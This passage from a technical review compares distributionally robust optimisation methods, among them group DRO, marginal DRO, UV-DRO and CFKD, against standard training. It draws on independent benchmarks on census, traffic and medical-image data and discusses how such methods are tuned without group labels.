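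### Consequences for unmeasured variables

UV-DRO is also a reweighting method. The gradient of its objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual losses, and the unmeasured variable $c$ affects only the weights. If a network fits every training label perfectly, all the losses are zero and so is the objective, whatever values of $c$ the annotators supply. The joint DRO, marginal DRO and ERM objectives are then zero too, so none of the four can be reduced further.

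In the heart-disease example, no model could fit the training data perfectly when obesity was the only feature, because many patients shared the same input but had different outcomes. If the records instead contained hundreds of measurements, enough to tell every patient apart, a large network could memorise who fell ill, including those who did so by chance. Its training loss would then be zero for both smokers and non-smokers, so further training with the groups reweighted would not change it, even if smoking were recorded perfectly.

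In the published tests of UV-DRO, Srivastava and colleagues used only linear and logistic regression. Their police model fit 2,000 stops using only 27 recorded reasons. The gains from crowdworkers' answers are therefore weak evidence of how the same answers would affect a deep network trained in the usual way.

One way to combine the two would be to train a network by ERM, collect explanations for a few thousand held-out examples, and fit only the last layer with the UV-DRO objective. That problem would be convex, and the matrix of transfers between examples would be small enough to handle. No published study appears to have tried this. Hill and colleagues' results suggest that success would depend on how well the under-represented cases could be identified from the explanations, and Stromberg and colleagues' formula suggests that a rare group would need many examples per feature.

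Strong regularisation or early stopping would be simpler, but the designer has to choose the penalty strength or when to stop. Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which a designer cannot measure without group labels.

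## How the methods perform in independent comparisons, and how they are tuned

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from the methods' inventors, who also chose the datasets and baselines. Independent comparisons have been less favourable. Early ones include DomainBed (2021), which tests image classifiers on a new type of image; WILDS (2021), which collects shifts that occur in practice, such as a move from one hospital to another; and a benchmark of subpopulation shifts by Yang and colleagues (2023). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the results of such benchmarks as mixed and note that ERM sometimes matched or outperformed the methods meant to improve on it.

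Later comparisons added tabular data, where a missing variable is more likely to matter, and training sets with very few minority examples. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), DRO and group DRO mostly matched or underperformed standard models, both before and after the shift.

### Census and traffic records

Liu and colleagues, whose census study traced most large accuracy losses to changes in how the label depends on the features, also compared 22 training methods. Five were DRO methods: CVaR, chi-square DRO, trimmed versions of both, and group DRO. For each pair of populations, they tried 200 combinations of settings per method and kept the one most accurate on held-out data from the source population. Group DRO grouped the census data by sex and the traffic data by hour of the day.

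The table covers the seven shifts the study examined most closely. The first two numeric columns give the drop in accuracy for a standard tree-based model and the share of that drop due to a change in the distribution of the label given the features. The $R^2$ measures how well accuracy on the source population predicted accuracy on the target, across all methods and settings.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to label given features | $R^2$ | DRO competitive? |
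|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 | No |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 | Yes |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 | No |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 | No |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 | No |
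| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 | Yes |

The type of shift does not predict where DRO did well. It was competitive under the purest covariate shift, but also in Bogotá, where the whole drop in performance came from a change in how the label depends on the features. "Competitive" here means only that DRO kept up with the other methods.

All five DRO methods trained neural networks, while the most accurate models were usually ensembles of decision trees, so part of DRO's disadvantage comes from the kind of model. The tree ensembles were competitive on six of the seven shifts, but their accuracy fell about as much as other models' did. They seem to have fitted the source population better without being more robust. Applying Just Train Twice and other reweighting methods to trees brought no clear improvement over the same trees without reweighting.

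The study also casts doubt on some of the datasets that researchers use to test robustness. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group in each of five popular datasets, including COMPAS, and tested it on the smallest. They then calculated the relative regret:

$$\frac{\text{loss of the source model on the target}}{\text{lowest achievable loss on the target}} - 1.$$

With the squared loss, this is 0.310/0.232 − 1, or 34%, for patients who are not obese in the heart-disease example. The regret was small in all five datasets, so the model for the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as a model built for the smallest group. Results on COMPAS are therefore a poor guide to how a method handles a shift in a missing variable.

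A revised version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), covers 60,000 combinations of methods and settings. It concludes that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and how settings were chosen mattered more than the uncertainty set or its size.

*Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* analyses about 10,000 DRO models and reports that DRO was unreliable even for accuracy in the worst state, which is close to what it tries to optimise. One reason is that the worst-case distributions did not resemble real target populations. To test this, the researchers trained tree-based models on the worst-case distribution from one DRO method to predict public health insurance. Accuracy in the worst of 50 states improved, but overall accuracy across the states fell a lot. One of the researchers, Hongseok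 Namkoong, co-invented marginal DRO, so he had no obvious motive to understate what DRO can do.

Namkoong also tested marginal DRO on shifts between age groups, allowing only some of the features to shift. Its performance varied greatly with the choice of features. The researchers had picked those that differed most between the age groups, which requires data from the ages the model will be used on. The performance of a related method, which lets the label shift together with some of the features, also varied greatly with the choice of features on the shift from Nebraska to Louisiana.

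*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extends the comparison to 7,650 shifts, enough for every ordered pair of 51 regions in three census tasks, and again describes robust methods as ineffective on real tabular shifts. The paper instead uses a language model to convert each record into a numerical representation. The language model's input can include facts about the region, which may partly make up for missing variables, but the designer can supply those facts only if they know where the predictor will be used.

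### Training with eight minority images

Delzer and Bender tested methods for correcting spurious correlations when minority examples are very scarce, as they often are in medical imaging. Bender co-invented one of the methods, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), so the study is independent only for the others, which include group DRO and last-layer retraining.

The researchers used five image tasks, each with one known spurious feature:

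- **Squares:** classify a small square as dark or bright, when the brightness of the background is correlated with the class.
- **Smiling:** recognise smiles in CelebA, when the opacity of an added watermark is correlated with smiling.
- **Blond:** recognise blond hair in CelebA, when gender is correlated with hair colour.
- **Tissue:** detect breast cancer in microscope images from two hospitals whose images differ in colour.
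- **Follicles:** judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, when size is correlated with maturity.

For each of the first four tasks, they built two datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric set, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of images, so two of the four groups each make up only 1% of the data. In the asymmetric set, one group makes up 1%. Each rare group therefore has eight training and two validation images. The follicle data are less extreme, with at least 93 training images in every group.

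The researchers trained one network by ERM on each training set and then applied every correction method to that network. Group DRO updated all the network's layers. Last-layer retraining used eight images from each group, or 93 for the follicles.

They ran both methods twice, first with the true group labels and then with labels from a tool called SpRAy. SpRAy makes a heatmap of the parts of each image that influenced the network's prediction, then clusters similar heatmaps. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. A dash means SpRAy produced no usable labels.

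| Training set in Delzer and Bender | ERM | Last layer, true labels | Last layer, SpRAy labels | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 34.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 40.8 | 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 1.5 | – | 42.7 | – | 84.4 |
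| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 35.8 | – | 39.4 | – | 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 41.8 | – | 43.0 | – | 67.9 |
| Tissue, symmetric | 9.2 | 23.0 | – | 53.9 | – | 45.9 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 42.1 | 60.5 | 57.5 | 75.6 | 38.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 66.7 |

With true labels, group DRO raised the mean of the nine figures from 22% to 48%, and last-layer retraining raised it to 36%. Both results are far below the accuracies near 90% that the two methods reached on the bird photographs.

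The design put both group DRO and last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. In seven of the nine training sets, the ERM network already classified every training image correctly, which left little loss for group DRO to reweight. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start. Last-layer retraining normally uses held-out images, but the researchers drew its 32 images from the training set so that every method had the same data, and the network had usually learned those images already. On the follicles, the network classified only 81.6% of the retraining images correctly before retraining, and last-layer retraining had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method.

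SpRAy's labels were usable for only five of the nine sets. On those five, using them instead of true labels lowered mean worst-group accuracy by about 3 points for group DRO and 5 for last-layer retraining. Accuracy on individual sets changed much more. On the asymmetric tissue set, group DRO fell from 75.6% with true labels to 38.6% with SpRAy's, below the uncorrected network. On the symmetric smiling set, it rose from 4.8% to 40.8%, although only 20% of the images that SpRAy had assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. Bad labels are unlikely to be better than true ones, and the researchers attribute such reversals to having only two validation images per rare group.

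SpRAy also did not find the groups automatically in most cases. Standard clustering algorithms rarely gave usable results, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on plots of the heatmaps, knowing which spurious feature they were looking for. Sometimes the clusters reflected something else, such as a black bar across a few tissue images or the background colour in photographs of blond people. These may also have been spurious features that the network used, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

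CFKD had the highest mean worst-group accuracy, 63%, without using group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the network must have relied on something irrelevant, so CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The researchers used a second network as the teacher and trained it on data with equal-sized groups, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. A human expert would have had to judge about 4,000 altered images per dataset instead. CFKD also lowered worst-group accuracy on the asymmetric tissue set, and the researchers could not find out why.

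### Shifts inside a known group

Group DRO assumes that a group's training examples represent the group, but eight images are unlikely to do so. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this assumption by splitting standard datasets into training and test sets differently, so that a minority group's test examples differed from its training examples. They report that existing robust methods consistently failed under these shifts, even though the groups stayed the same.

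Their remedy is an uncertainty set with two levels:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_g \beta_g Q_g : \ \beta_g \ge 0,\ \sum_g \beta_g = 1,\ W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}.$$

The weights $\beta_g$ allow any mixture of groups, as in group DRO. The last condition also lets each group's distribution $P_g$ change to a nearby distribution $Q_g$. The distance $W_\infty$ limits how far any single example can move, and examples must keep their labels. Distances are measured between outputs of the network's second-to-last layer, where images with similar content should be close together. A chi-square or CVaR set around each group would not work here because it could only reweight the eight images, whereas the new set allows images that the sample lacks.

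The radius shrinks as a group grows, and in the bird dataset it is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. For a two-class linear last layer with weights $w$, the worst shift lowers every margin in group $g$ by $\epsilon\|w\|/\sqrt{n_g}$, so the classifier needs larger margins on small groups. If the representation is fixed, this requirement can still affect the final classifier after it fits every training example, unlike group DRO's size adjustment, which only changes the group weights.

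Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, propose a similar set that limits the average distance examples move instead of the maximum. In practice, they replace the limit with a penalty. Each training step first shifts every example to increase

$$\text{loss} - \gamma \times \text{distance moved},$$

then makes the usual group DRO updates with the resulting losses. The penalty $\gamma$ is the same for every group, so the method does not automatically allow larger shifts in small groups. The researchers report advantages over ERM, ordinary DRO and group DRO on financial data. So far, only the inventors have tested either method, and both require group labels. They also add a setting, $\epsilon$ or $\gamma$, that the designer has to choose.

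### Choosing α, L and the stopping time

Minimising the training objective is not a useful way to choose these settings. A smaller α or a larger $L$ enlarges the uncertainty set, which cannot lower the worst-case loss. Picking the values with the lowest objective would therefore always lead to α = 1 or $L = 0$, both of which are ERM. The objective is also a poor guide to early stopping, since it usually keeps falling as training continues.

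Tuning is usually guided by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels and enough examples in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender instead averaged the accuracies of the four groups. If a rare group has only two validation images, each one changes this score by 12.5 points, while an image from a group of 98 changes it by about a quarter of a point. A model that is right on half of a rare group has a 25% chance of classifying both images correctly, and among 20 such models with unrelated errors, at least one would almost certainly do so. Real candidates make similar errors, so the risk is lower, but a long search still favours models that scored well by luck.

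Choosing the wrong candidate model can lower accuracy substantially. One method in the study penalises a network's sensitivity to the spurious feature. On the symmetric smiling set, its average accuracy over the groups was 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with SpRAy labels. But one of the 20 highest-scoring candidates trained with SpRAy labels was about as accurate as the best model trained with true labels, so most of the loss of nearly 12 points came from choosing the wrong candidate. On the follicles, another method reached 76.6% with true labels, but changing one setting would have raised this to 81.1%.

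Group DRO was more consistent, which Delzer and Bender attribute partly to it having few settings to tune. But it often trained for several hundred passes through the data, and each pass added another possible stopping point. More validation data would help, but measuring 50% accuracy on a group with a standard error of 5 points takes 100 examples from that group, or 10,000 validation examples if the group makes up 1% of the data.

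When the groups are unmeasured, the designer needs a substitute for worst-group accuracy to tune a method. On the shift from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues compared three tuning rules that use only Californian data: the highest average accuracy, the smallest gap between known subgroups, and the highest accuracy on the worst known subgroup. The results did not differ significantly, but tuning by accuracy on Puerto Rican data markedly improved the DRO methods.

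The $R^2$ values may explain why the Californian rules were so uninformative. For the shift from younger to older Californians, accuracy on the source population predicted accuracy on the target well ($R^2 = 0.84$). For Puerto Rico, where command of English was missing from the data, $R^2$ was only 0.19. Tuning on source data is therefore least reliable when a missing variable has shifted, which is when a designer would most want DRO to work.

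Labelled data from the target population are the best-supported substitute, but they change the problem because the designer can also train on them. Liu and colleagues added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data and found that this helped more when the examples came from the part of the population where the two places differed most. However, a sample from Puerto Rico does not show how the model would perform in a third place.

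Another possibility is to use the highest losses on validation data, as Kim and colleagues did for their survival models. This needs no group labels, but someone still has to choose what fraction of losses to count. The rule also shares joint DRO's main weakness, because high losses may reflect chance in the labels instead of a badly served group.

CFKD instead stops training when the teacher agrees most often that an altered image has changed class. This worked well on most of the nine sets, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2% on the asymmetric tissue set. The rule also relies on a teacher who can recognise the true class from the input, which nobody could do for a record that contains only obesity.

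None of these comparisons measures how much performance is lost when α or $L$ is chosen without group labels or target data, and no published study appears to have done so. A designer can treat α as a decision about the smallest group to protect, but cannot get a similar interpretation of $L$ from the data.

Even perfect group labels leave open what to measure, because some groups, like some topics in language modelling, are harder to predict than others. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, address this problem for patients who have had different medical tests, some of which are more informative than others. Instead of the worst group's loss, they minimise its excess loss,

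$$\max_g \big( L_g(\theta) - L_g^\star \big),$$

where $L_g^\star$ is the lowest loss the model class can achieve for group $g$. They estimate it by training separate models on each group and testing them on held-out patients, then lower the estimate by a margin that is wider for small groups.

In the heart-disease example, this would lower the prediction for patients who are not obese from 40% to 22.5%, halfway between the disease rates of smokers and non-smokers. At 22.5%, each group's squared loss exceeds its lowest possible value (0.24 for smokers and 0.0475 for non-smokers) by the same amount. The smokers' loss rises from 0.240 to 0.271, but the average loss falls from 0.177 to 0.097.

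On medical data, the researchers report worst-group losses up to 79% lower than those of existing methods. Their model is also trained to share what it learns about each class across groups, so the change of objective accounts for only part of the reduction. The method needs known groups, and the reference losses would be especially hard to estimate for an unrecorded group.

### Results by kind of shift

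The table compares each method with ERM on the worst group or the shifted population. A dash means that none of the studies described so far directly tests that comparison. Apart from Namkoong's analysis, the evidence for marginal DRO and UV-DRO comes mainly from the papers that introduced them.

| Kind of shift | Joint DRO | Marginal DRO | UV-DRO | Group DRO | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
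| Groups change in size | Gain on some datasets, harm on others | Small gain on COMPAS | Gain on rotated digits | Gain, if regularised | Gain, if tuned with group labels |
| The same, with eight training examples in the rarest groups | – | – | – | Usually a gain with true labels; gain or harm with inferred ones | – |
| Mainly the inputs change, in tabular data | No consistent gain | Gain in simulations; varies with the chosen features in census data | – | No consistent gain | No gain |
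| Mainly the label given the inputs changes, in tabular data | No consistent gain | Gain on wine, none on police stops | Small gain on police stops | No consistent gain | No gain |
| Examples change within a known group | – | – | – | No reliable protection | – |
| Some training labels are wrong | Harm, which trimming reduces | – | – | – | – |
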